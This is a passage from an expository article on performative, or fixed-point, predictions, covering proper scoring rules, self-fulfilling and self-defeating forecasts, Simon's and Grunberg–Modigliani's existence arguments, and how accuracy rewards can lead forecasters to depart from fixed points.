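# Fixed-point predictions: forecasting when the forecast changes the outcome

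## What is an honest prediction when the prediction changes the outcome?

A fixed-point prediction is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. The idea matters wherever a forecast can influence the event it predicts. A newspaper that predicts a bank run may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a navigation service that names the fastest route may fill it with cars. Such forecasts are called performative predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act, such as an apology or a promise, instead of describing one. The term reached machine learning in 2020, with a paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and others.

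*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public predictions, which can have one. A forecaster whose prediction stays private can be honest by reporting what they believe. When the prediction is public, this rule no longer determines a single number, because what the forecaster believes depends on what they report.

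### Forecasts that have no influence

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that it will rain tomorrow. Write y = 1 if it rains and y = 0 if it does not. Someone who wants to pay the forecaster for good work needs a rule that turns p and y into a reward or a penalty, and a careless rule will distort the forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters who faced scoring systems that tempted them to "hedge" and to predict something other than what they expected. His remedy was a squared penalty. For a yes-or-no event the Brier penalty is (p − y)², so a forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier himself added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

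If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p affects the expected penalty only through the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals the forecaster's belief q and positive otherwise. Reporting q is therefore the only way to minimize the expected penalty. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The remaining term, q(1 − q), reflects how uncertain the weather is, and changing the report can't reduce it as long as the forecast doesn't influence the weather.

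Squaring the gap is essential here. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with first stating this property clearly, in 1956. Many rules are strictly proper, including the Brier penalty and the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Some authors write these rules as rewards and others as penalties, with no difference in substance. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that forecast, uses the Brier penalty because an entrant cannot improve its expected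 score by misreporting, whereas it could raise its trading profits by placing larger bets on near-certain events.

All of this assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Most of the literature leaves this assumption unstated, though *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy did state it. The assumption is safe enough for rain, but it may be false for elections, bank runs and traffic.

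### The response function

Take an election in which a well-known forecaster may publish the probability p that a certain candidate wins. If the forecaster publishes nothing, the candidate's chance is 0.5. A published forecast changes this, because some voters and donors prefer to back a likely winner. Let the chance after publication be

f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p.

In this invented example, each extra ten percentage points in the forecast add two and a half points to the candidate's chance of winning. That chance is 45% if the forecast is 0% and 70% if the forecast is 100%. The rule f, which gives the probability of the event for each possible prediction, is called the response function.

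| Published forecast p | Resulting chance f(p) | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Suppose the forecaster sincerely concludes that the race is even and publishes 50%. Once people read the forecast, the chance rises to 57.5%, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 57.5% would still be slightly wrong, because it would produce a chance of about 59.4%. Only a forecast of 60% is still correct after people read it. A prediction p with f(p) = p is a fixed point, and here the equation p = 0.45 + 0.25p has the single solution 0.6. Other response functions can have several fixed points, or none.

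A forecaster can have a response function while still being quite unsure how the forecast will affect the outcome. Suppose the press is equally likely to ignore the forecast, which leaves the candidate's probability of winning at 0.5, or to cover it widely, which changes that probability to 0.4 + 0.5p. The average of the two is 0.45 + 0.25p, the function above. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat f in this way, as the expert's own belief about the event given each possible report, averaged over everything else the expert is unsure of. They assume that the expert knows f and that the person who asks for the forecast does not.

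The function f also has to describe cause and effect. Forecasts of rain are correlated with rain, though no forecast makes it rain. Boeken and colleagues therefore define f through an intervention, as the probability the event would have if one set the forecast to a given value and left the rest of the world as it is. They define a forecast as correct when it equals the distribution of outcomes that results from issuing it, which is again the condition for a fixed point.

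### Three things that "honest" could mean

In the election, an "honest" prediction could mean the forecaster's belief before announcing anything, the candidate's chance of winning if the forecaster had kept silent, or the forecaster's belief after the announcement. When the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, all three are the same number, so nobody needs to choose between them.

The forecaster's belief before the announcement is the most natural candidate, but also the least stable, because it depends on what the forecaster expects to announce. A forecaster who hasn't considered publication will put the chance at 50%. One who expects to publish either 60% or nothing, with equal likelihood, should put it at 55%, the average of the 60% and 50% chances that would result. But publishing 55% raises the chance to 58.75%. A sincere report of the earlier belief is therefore out of date once it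 is published, and the size of the error depends on what the forecaster expected to announce.

The chance under silence does not have this problem. It is 50% whatever the forecaster does, and "without this forecast, the race would have been even" remains true after publication. Some writers on AI safety want predictions of this sort from an "oracle AI", a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues mention proposals to have such a system predict only worlds that it cannot influence. The drawback is that the prediction describes a situation that no longer exists once the forecast is published. A reader who takes the 50% as the candidate's current chance is off by seven and a half points.

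Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it equals what the expert believes after making it, so honest reports are exactly the fixed points. They choose this definition because a reader can rely on a report p when making decisions if the gap between p and f(p), the probability of the event given that report, is zero or small. If nothing limits the gap, the real probability may be far above or below p, and the report supports no useful conclusion.

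Suppose a reader can buy a ticket for €55 that pays €100 if the candidate wins, and that the purchase doesn't affect the election. If the forecaster publishes 50%, the reader values the ticket at €50 and declines. But once that forecast is published, the candidate's chance of winning is 57.5%, so the ticket is worth €57.50 on average. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the reader buys the ticket, and it is worth €60 on average, as the forecast implies. A reader who knew the response function could have worked out the 57.5% from the published 50%. The fixed point is useful to everyone else, because they can take it at face value without knowing how voters respond to forecasts.

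Small departures from the fixed point do little harm. In the election, the gap between forecast and result is always three quarters of the distance from p to 0.6, so a forecast of 58% misses by 1.5 percentage points, which would affect few decisions.

A forecaster who thought the race was even that morning does not exaggerate by reporting 60%, because the forecaster believes that figure by the time anyone reads it. One may still feel uneasy about calling the report honest. The forecaster made it accurate partly by raising the candidate's chance by ten points, and a standard that only compares the report with the result doesn't account for that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that fixed points are not all one might care about, and that some may be better than others. Their standard is best read as a minimum for a usable forecast. Rewarding accuracy won't necessarily produce fixed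 points, because the forecaster's choice of p now affects the uncertainty term q(1 − q) as well as the error term.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction is correct partly because someone made it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A self-defeating prediction moves the outcome away from what it predicted. Their example is a forecast of light traffic, which draws drivers to the road. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that prompts governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise.

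Both kinds occur in the election. A forecast of 60% is self-fulfilling because it raises the chance from 50% to 60%. A forecast of 50% would have been right if kept private, but publishing it raises the chance to 57.5%, so it is self-defeating. A forecast of 80% is neither, because it raises the chance towards 80% but only as far as 65%. Boeken and colleagues' formal definition of a self-defeating prophecy is broader than their verbal description. It covers every forecast that differs from the resulting distribution, including the 80% forecast and even a mistaken forecast of an event that nobody can influence.

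Oesterheld and colleagues use "fixed point" and "self-fulfilling" interchangeably. When an earlier version of their work appeared online in 2022, a reader objected that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise meets the definition of a fixed point, yet no one would call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the forecast does not cause the sunrise. The researchers accepted this and suggested that the common meaning of "self-fulfilling" perhaps requires at least two possible fixed points, so that the forecast helps to settle which one comes about.

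The concession is right, but the proposed repair excludes too much. It leaves out the election, which has only one fixed point, even though a forecast of 60% comes true partly through its own effect. A better test is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without a forecast. The forecast changes the candidate's chance of winning but doesn't change the chance of sunrise.

### Why calibration does not settle the matter

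Forecasters often check their work for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, 70% of them happen. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on optimistic pundits who gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance when they came about only 15% of the time. In a long run of elections like the one above, a calibration check would also reveal the error of a forecaster who always published 50%, since the candidates would win 57.5% of the time.

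A forecaster cannot simply ignore response functions and aim to be calibrated, because many different forecasts are calibrated. Foster and Vohra consider weather that alternates strictly between dry and wet days. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is a forecast that names each day's weather correctly. Forecasts of 10% on dry days and 90% on wet days are not calibrated, although they are far more informative than 50% every day. Foster and Vohra also describe a method of randomising forecasts that lets someone with no knowledge of meteorology be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Brier had already warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are.

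When forecasts influence outcomes, two calibrated forecasters can publish different forecasts and cause different outcomes. In the version of the election where the press ignores half of all forecasts, a forecaster who cannot tell which half publishes 60% every time. The candidates win 50% of the elections without coverage and 70% of those with it, or 60% overall, so the forecaster is calibrated. A second forecaster, who knows in advance whether the press will report the forecast, publishes 50% when it won't and 80% when it will. This forecaster is also calibrated, because the candidates win 50% of the elections without coverage and 80% of those with it (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8), but their overall win rate rises to 65%. Calibration alone therefore cannot determine which set of forecasts to publish.

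Calibrated forecasts can even be about as inaccurate as the situation allows. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is a fixed point. But if a forecaster switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50%, the errors cancel, and the forecasts pass any calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. Their expected Brier penalty is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A constant forecast of 0% or 100% also misses the resulting chance by one point, but its expected penalty is 0.01.

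## When does a correct prediction exist, and why can there be several?

In the invented election, exactly one forecast is still correct after publication. Morgenstern believed that no economic forecast could stay correct after publication. He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, which makes Dover the better choice again, and the reasoning never ends. A forecaster who tries to allow for the public's reaction seems to face the same problem, because each corrected forecast causes a new reaction and so needs another correction.

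A 1929 review, reprinted in Hendry and Morgan (1995) as *Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting*, praised Morgenstern's courage in challenging the institutes then spending heavily on business forecasts. The reviewer thought the book deserved close attention even if its specific arguments proved unsound. Its main argument is incomplete. Morgenstern was right that a public forecast can change the outcome, but such a forecast can still be correct, as the 60% forecast in the election shows. To rule out correct forecasts, Morgenstern would have had to show that the public's reaction always makes the result differ from the forecast.

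### Merton's bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, and anxious depositors ruin it by withdrawing their savings. The sociologist Robert Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. He wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false description of a situation and causes behavior that makes the description true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Merton left the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", to a footnote.

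In the parable, either of two predictions would have been correct. The rumor came true, but Merton stressed that the bank would have survived for years without it, so a trusted announcement that the bank was safe would also have come true.

Merton's main concern was racial prejudice, and there he had some evidence that a different belief leads to different facts. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers as strikebreakers. This left many Black workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief. Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries where unions had begun to admit Black members.

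### The reply from economics

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) used a model of the market for an ordinary commodity to answer the claim that public forecasts must fail. The price in this model depends on the price that suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let R(P) be the price that results when the forecast is P. A correct public forecast is therefore a price P for which R(P) = P.

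Take an invented market for potatoes. If farmers expect a high price, they plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Without any forecast they expect €10 a sack, and the price turns out to be €7. If they fully believe a published forecast P, the price will be

R(P) = 12 − 0.5P.

An economist who knows all this can privately predict €7. But if the economist publishes €7, farmers plant less and the price rises to €8.50. If the economist publishes €8 instead, the price is exactly €8.

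Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists whenever the quantities involved are bounded and the functions that connect them are continuous. Continuous functions have no jumps, so a small enough change in the forecast changes the price only slightly. They wrote in their conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) quotes in full in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, that both conditions normally hold in the world. Their proof assumes that a correct private prediction is possible, but they did not argue that it is. They thought the main difficulties of predicting social events were those of private prediction.

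Palacio-Vera objects that this understates what the public forecaster has to know. The forecaster needs to know the whole function R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Suppose that farmers in the potato market expect the average of the forecast and the €10 they would have expected anyway. The correct forecast is then €7.60, and a forecast of €8 leads to a price of €7.50. The fixed point therefore depends on how much farmers trust the forecast. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct forecast may exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Perdomo makes a similar complaint about the 1954 papers, which prove that a correct forecast exists but give no efficient way to find it.

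### Simon's election argument

In 1954, Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek's work, asked the same question about elections. Publishing a forecast may produce a bandwagon effect, in which voters move to the candidate who is ahead, or an underdog effect, in which they move to the one who is behind. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness.

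The underdog effect looks like the harder case for a forecaster. Suppose a candidate would receive 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. In a close race, suppose each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% lowers the candidate's share by two points, and each point below 50% raises it by two. These figures are shares of the vote, whereas the earlier election example used chances of winning. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate receives 48% and loses. If the pollster publishes 48% instead, the candidate receives 56%, and a forecast of 56% produces 40%. Each correction misses by more than the one before, much as Morgenstern feared.

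Yet a correct forecast exists. If the pollster publishes 50⅔%, which is two thirds of a point above 50%, the candidate loses one and a third points and ends up with 50⅔%.

Simon's argument shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it as a drawing exercise:

1. Draw a square. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis the resulting vote share, both from 0 to 100%.
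2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points on it stand for correct forecasts, because forecast and result are equal there.
3. Mark the result of a 0% forecast on the left edge. Since no vote share is below zero, this point is on or above the diagonal.
4. Mark the result of a 100% forecast on the right edge. Since no vote share exceeds 100%, this point is on or below the diagonal.
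5. Join the two points without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that place is correct.

The same proof works for the probability of a yes-or-no event. Let f be a continuous response function and let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) = f(0) is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. The proof holds whether people follow the forecast or react against it.

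In the underdog example, there is no underdog when the forecast is exactly 50%, so the candidate still receives 52% and the line is above the diagonal at that point. The line must then meet the diagonal somewhere between 50% and 100%. So there is a correct forecast with the same winner the election would have had without a forecast, even though publishing 52% would have made the other candidate win.

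The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 result to mean that a correct public forecast is possible if repeated corrections to the forecast converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this misunderstands the theorem. In the underdog election, the corrections swing ever more widely, but a forecaster who knows how voters react can still solve the equation f(p) = p and publish the answer the first time.

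### More than two outcomes

In an election with three candidates, a forecast consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each forecast corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that a particular candidate will win. The response function maps every point in the triangle to a point in the same triangle, possibly itself.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a region to itself leaves at least one point where it was, provided the region is bounded, includes its edges and is convex. Convex means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This requirement matters because, for example, rotating a ring about its center moves every point on it. The set of probability forecasts over any finite number of outcomes meets all three requirements, so, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, a fixed point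 always exists if f is continuous.

Suppose a forecast for three candidates changes their chances when it is published. The first candidate's chance becomes the one forecast for the second, the second's becomes the one forecast for the third, and the third's becomes the one forecast for the first. A forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% then leads to chances of 30%, 20% and 50%. A forecaster who keeps publishing the latest chances returns to the original forecast after three steps, having been wrong every time. The fixed point is a forecast of one third for each candidate.

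### Is the argument sound?

Simon's theorem shows that a correct forecast exists even when voters react strongly to it, provided their reactions are continuous. Pollsters' past successes don't establish this, because their forecasts may have been correct only because voters paid little attention to them. Whether real reactions are continuous is an empirical question.

In his book *Impossibility*, John Barrow attacked the use of continuity. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in a 1998 review that the objection "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction. Barrow answered in a letter that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. A voter can't give a candidate half a vote, for example.

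In a large election this makes little practical difference. Suppose a million people vote, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than ten votes. Unless some forecast is exactly right, there are two forecasts, one vote apart, where the lower is too low and the higher is too high. Their errors add up to at most eleven votes, so one of them is off by five votes or fewer. Barrow is right about small groups, though. If one person always does the opposite of what a forecaster announces, and the forecaster can only announce "yes" or "no", no announcement is correct.

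*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that the 1954 result has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics. It also reports a criticism, which it traces to Henshel (1995), that the theorem rarely applies because continuous reactions do not fit what we know of society. This objection is more serious, because even a large population can react abruptly if many people follow the same rule or wait for the same official decision.

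### An epidemic with no correct forecast

Boeken and colleagues turn their Covid-19 example into a precise case of such a decision. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and otherwise do nothing. In this simplified world, distancing always prevents the wave of infections, and without distancing the wave always comes. The response function is therefore

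f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = 0 if p > 0.5.

A forecast of 50% or less makes a wave certain, and a forecast above 50% leads to no wave. No forecast is correct, since each misses by at least 50 percentage points. In Simon's drawing, the line runs along the top of the square to the middle, then drops to the bottom without touching the diagonal.

The example requires the forecaster to know exactly when officials will act. Suppose instead that the forecaster believes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of a wave then falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the published forecast rises from 45% to 55%. A forecast of 50% is now a fixed point, because it gives officials an even chance of acting. Uncertainty about other people's rules can thus make f continuous even if each rule has a sharp threshold. This weakens Henshel's objection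 when f describes a forecaster's beliefs.

But this fixed point is not much use. A forecast of 49% makes the chance of a wave 60%, and a forecast of 51% makes it 40%, so a tiny error in the forecast causes a large error in the result. Anyone who knew the true threshold could also tell from the published forecast whether the wave was coming.

Sudden reactions cause this problem only when they go against the forecast. Suppose a bank's depositors all withdraw their money if the forecast probability of a run is above 50%, and otherwise all leave it in. The jump is as abrupt as in the epidemic, but it goes upwards, and both 0% and 100% are correct forecasts. In general, if f never falls as p rises, a fixed point exists no matter how many jumps f has. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, because an upward jump can't take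 it from above the diagonal to below.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This counts against the assumption that the conditions of the 1954 theorem normally hold. The theorem also concerns forecasters who publish one definite forecast, and Perdomo shows that continuity is not needed if the forecaster may choose forecasts at random.

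### One correct forecast or several

The influence bound L is the most that the outcome probability can move per unit change in the prediction. In the first election example, L is 0.25. When L is below 1, there can be at most one fixed point. If there were two, p and q, their outcome probabilities f(p) = p and f(q) = q would be as far apart as the predictions, but an L below 1 means they must be closer together.

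This is part of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that the fixed point exists and gives a way to find it. The method is to start with any forecast, work out the chance that results from it, use that chance as the new forecast, and repeat. Each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L. In the election, each step cuts the forecast's distance from 60% by three quarters.

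A bound below 1 is sufficient for a single fixed point but not necessary. In the underdog election, each additional point in the forecast lowers the result by two points, yet there is still only one correct forecast. Having several correct forecasts requires a strong effect in the direction of the forecast. If p and q are two different fixed points, f rises by exactly as much as the forecast does between them, so its average slope there is 1 and its slope must be at least 1 somewhere between them. If f falls everywhere, it can't have more than one fixed point, however steeply it falls.

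Palacio-Vera connects these slopes to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think others will take. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money when they think others will. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, Palacio-Vera's model has a continuum of correct predictions. In the terms used here, f then follows the diagonal, so any number the forecaster announces comes true, even if the forecaster doesn't understand the situation.

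For elections, old evidence suggests a modest slope. Rochberg cites a 1960s review that found no evidence that pre-election polls and early broadcasts of results had a large net effect on the outcome, but could not rule out small effects. The direction of the effect is harder to establish. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which studies prediction markets, argues that the same published probability can draw supporters to the favorite, make the favorite's supporters complacent, or rouse the opposition. These effects can occur together and are often impossible to separate. If a market gives a candidate an 85% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may have been mistaken from the start, or it may have helped cause the defeat.

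If no published forecast would move the result by more than one percentage point, every fixed point lies within one point of the result that would occur without a forecast. A forecaster who publishes that result will be off by at most one point, even without knowing whether bandwagon or underdog effects are stronger. A forecast of a bank run can change the outcome much more, because each depositor who withdraws gives the others a better reason to do the same.

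### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, whose depositors read the newspaper before deciding whether to withdraw. In their example, the resulting probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. Between forecasts of 30% and about 77%, f rises more steeply than the diagonal, which lets it cross the diagonal three times.

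They differ in what happens when a forecaster starts slightly off and revises the forecast. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, works out the resulting chance of a run, publishes that number instead, and repeats the process.

| Number of revisions | Starting at 50% | Starting at 60% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 60% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 60% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 60% | 80.3% |
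| 10 | 11.6% | 60% | 88.0% |

A forecast that starts at 50% drifts down towards 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up towards 90%. The slope of f explains why. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so a forecast that is one point off leads to a result only about 0.4 points off. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink there too. Both are attracting fixed points, meaning that repeated revision returns to them after a small disturbance. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each revision makes a small error about 22% larger. This makes 60% a tipping point, with revision leading to 10% from any forecast below it and to 90% from any above it.

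The same test applies to fixed points in general. If the slope is between −1 and 1, the fixed point is attracting. If the slope is greater than 1, forecasts move away from the fixed point in one direction. If the slope is less than −1, as in the underdog election, they move away while jumping from one side to the other.

A tipping point is a correct forecast. If the newspaper publishes 60% once and never revises it, the forecast is as accurate as one of 10% or 90%, and publishing 58% instead would miss the resulting chance by only about half a point. The instability matters when the forecaster keeps revising. The table also assumes that depositors react to each new forecast as if they had seen no earlier one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of response "stateless". But depositors who withdrew their money after Monday's forecast may not bring it back after a calmer one on Tuesday.

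The example also shows that a forecast can be far from any fixed point even when its reporting error, the gap between p and f(p), is small. A forecast of 30% leads to a chance of 24.6%, so it misses by 5.4 points, although the nearest fixed point is 20 points away. No forecast from 10% to 100% misses by more than 5.4 points, so a reader who tolerates that much error would have to accept any forecast in that range.

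Requiring perfect accuracy still leaves three candidates, and more research on the depositors would not reduce their number, because the function f already describes how depositors react to every possible forecast. If the newspaper printed 10% for each of a hundred such banks, about ten would suffer runs, and if it printed 90%, about ninety would. Both sets of forecasts would be calibrated, and in either case the newspaper could cite its record, like Merton's prophet, as proof that it had understood the banks.

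Economists met the same difficulty when they built on the 1954 proofs. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, John Muth used the proofs in 1961 to develop the theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations agree on average with what their economy goes on to do. If several sets of expectations would each prove correct, the theory does not determine which of them people will hold. In the 1980s this problem led economists to study "sunspot" equilibria, in which an economy follows an unrelated signal because everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

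One could try to choose among the three forecasts by starting from the chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. Suppose that chance is 70%. The newspaper could pick the nearest fixed point, which is 60%, or it could start at 70% and keep revising its forecast, which would end up near 90%. Both rules seem reasonable, but their forecasts differ by about 30 points. Paying the newspaper for accuracy may also favor one fixed point over another, but not because that one describes the depositors better.

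## Does paying forecasters for accuracy lead them to a fixed point?

When a forecast can't affect the event, a strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe. When the forecast can affect the event, the same rule doesn't generally lead them to a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches the chance that results from publishing it. A forecaster who wants the best expected score will usually publish a number they know to be wrong, even when exactly one correct forecast exists.

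### Two ways to lower the penalty

When the forecast influences the event, the expected Brier penalty is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), but the chance q is now f(p). The first term is the square of the reporting error. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is, falling from 0.25 when the chance is 50% to zero as the outcome becomes certain. A forecaster with influence can therefore lower the expected penalty by being more accurate or by making the event easier to predict.

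In the election, where f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, the two terms come out as follows, with rounding.

| Published forecast p | Resulting chance q | Error term (p − q)² | Uncertainty term q(1 − q) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2444 | 0.2500 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 65% | 61.25% | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | 0.2388 |
| 70% | 62.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2344 | 0.2400 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.2500 |

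The expected penalty is 0.45 − 0.65p + 0.5p², which is lowest at p = 0.65. This is the score-maximizing report, known in the literature as "performatively optimal". A forecaster who publishes 65% knows that the candidate's chance will then be 61.25%, but still expects a lower penalty than for the correct forecast of 60%.

A forecaster can score better by moving away from the fixed point because small errors are barely penalized. Moving the forecast from 60% to 61% raises the error term by only about 0.00006, since that term grows with the square of the error. The same move lowers the uncertainty term by about 0.0005, nine times as much. The error term rises faster as the forecast increases, and at 65% it is rising as fast as the uncertainty term is falling.

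The incentive to depart from 60% is weak here. The forecaster reduces the penalty by about half a percent, and publishing 70% scores no better than publishing 60%. But the forecast is off by 3.75 percentage points, and a ranking by average score would put this forecaster ahead of a colleague who always published the correct 60%.

Sometimes the forecaster gains by understating the candidate's chance instead. Suppose voters favor the underdog, so that f(p) = 0.75 − 0.25p. The fixed point is again 60%, but now a lower forecast raises the candidate's chance. The best report is about 58.3%, which leads to a chance of about 60.4%. In both elections, the forecaster misreports in whichever direction moves the candidate's chance further from 50%.

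Boeken and colleagues give a cruder example of steering towards an easy problem. Suppose traffic jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on Route A, which sends all the cars to Route B, and earn a good score for a correct forecast there. The false forecast doesn't lower the forecaster's score, because no one drives on Route A to test it.

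### A formula for every proper rule

The Brier penalty is only one proper scoring rule, and another might not have this defect. Checking them one at a time would never settle the matter, but they all have a common form. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a rigorous version of a result by the statistician Leonard Savage. Write S(p, q) for the expected reward when the forecast is p and the chance of the event is q, so that higher is now better. Leaving aside some irregular cases, a rule for yes-or-no events is strictly proper exactly when

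S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

for some strictly convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upward everywhere. G′ is the slope of G.

The formula describes the tangent to the graph of G at the forecast p. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) draws a score as the gap between the curve and its tangent. The expected reward is the height of the tangent at p, measured at the true chance q. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the tangent drawn at q is higher there than any other. If q is fixed, the best forecast is therefore p = q, which has an expected reward of G(q).

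G(q) is the average reward for a correct forecast when the chance is q. For the Brier penalty, written as a negative reward, G(q) = −q(1 − q). This is the uncertainty term with its sign reversed, and its graph is U-shaped, with its lowest point at 50%.

A forecaster with influence chooses the tangent and also the place where its height counts, because q moves with p. The expected reward is then G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). If G′ and f are differentiable, its slope is

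G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p),

where G″ is the rate at which the slope of G changes. At a best report between 0 and 1, this must be zero, since otherwise a small move in one direction would improve the score. Rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is how much the forecaster overstates the chance. With the Brier penalty, G′(p) = 2p − 1 and G″(p) = 2, so the condition becomes p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5). In the first election this is 0.75p − 0.45 = 0.25(p − 0.5), and the solution is p = 0.65, as in the table.

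The condition only identifies candidates for the best report, and some of them can be worse than the reports around them. Finding the best report also requires comparing the candidates with forecasts of 0% and 100%, where the slope need not be zero.

### A forecaster with a stake in the outcome

In the formula for the best report, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence and G′(p) is the forecaster's stake in the outcome. This stake is the reward if the event happens minus the reward if it doesn't, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). A forecaster who has published 60% under the Brier rule loses 0.16 if the candidate wins and 0.36 if the candidate loses, so they have a reason to want the candidate to win.

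A trader who buys securities acquires the same kind of stake. A large class of prediction markets is known to be equivalent to scoring rules, as *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) notes. Suppose a forecaster must pay €1,000 times the Brier penalty. Tickets that pay €1 if the candidate wins can produce exactly the same payments. A dealer offers 20 tickets in each one-cent band of prices, from 0 to 100 cents. The trader starts with a debt of €1,000, due only if the candidate wins, and buys every ticket priced at or below some limit. Choosing a limit of 60 cents is the same as forecasting 60%.

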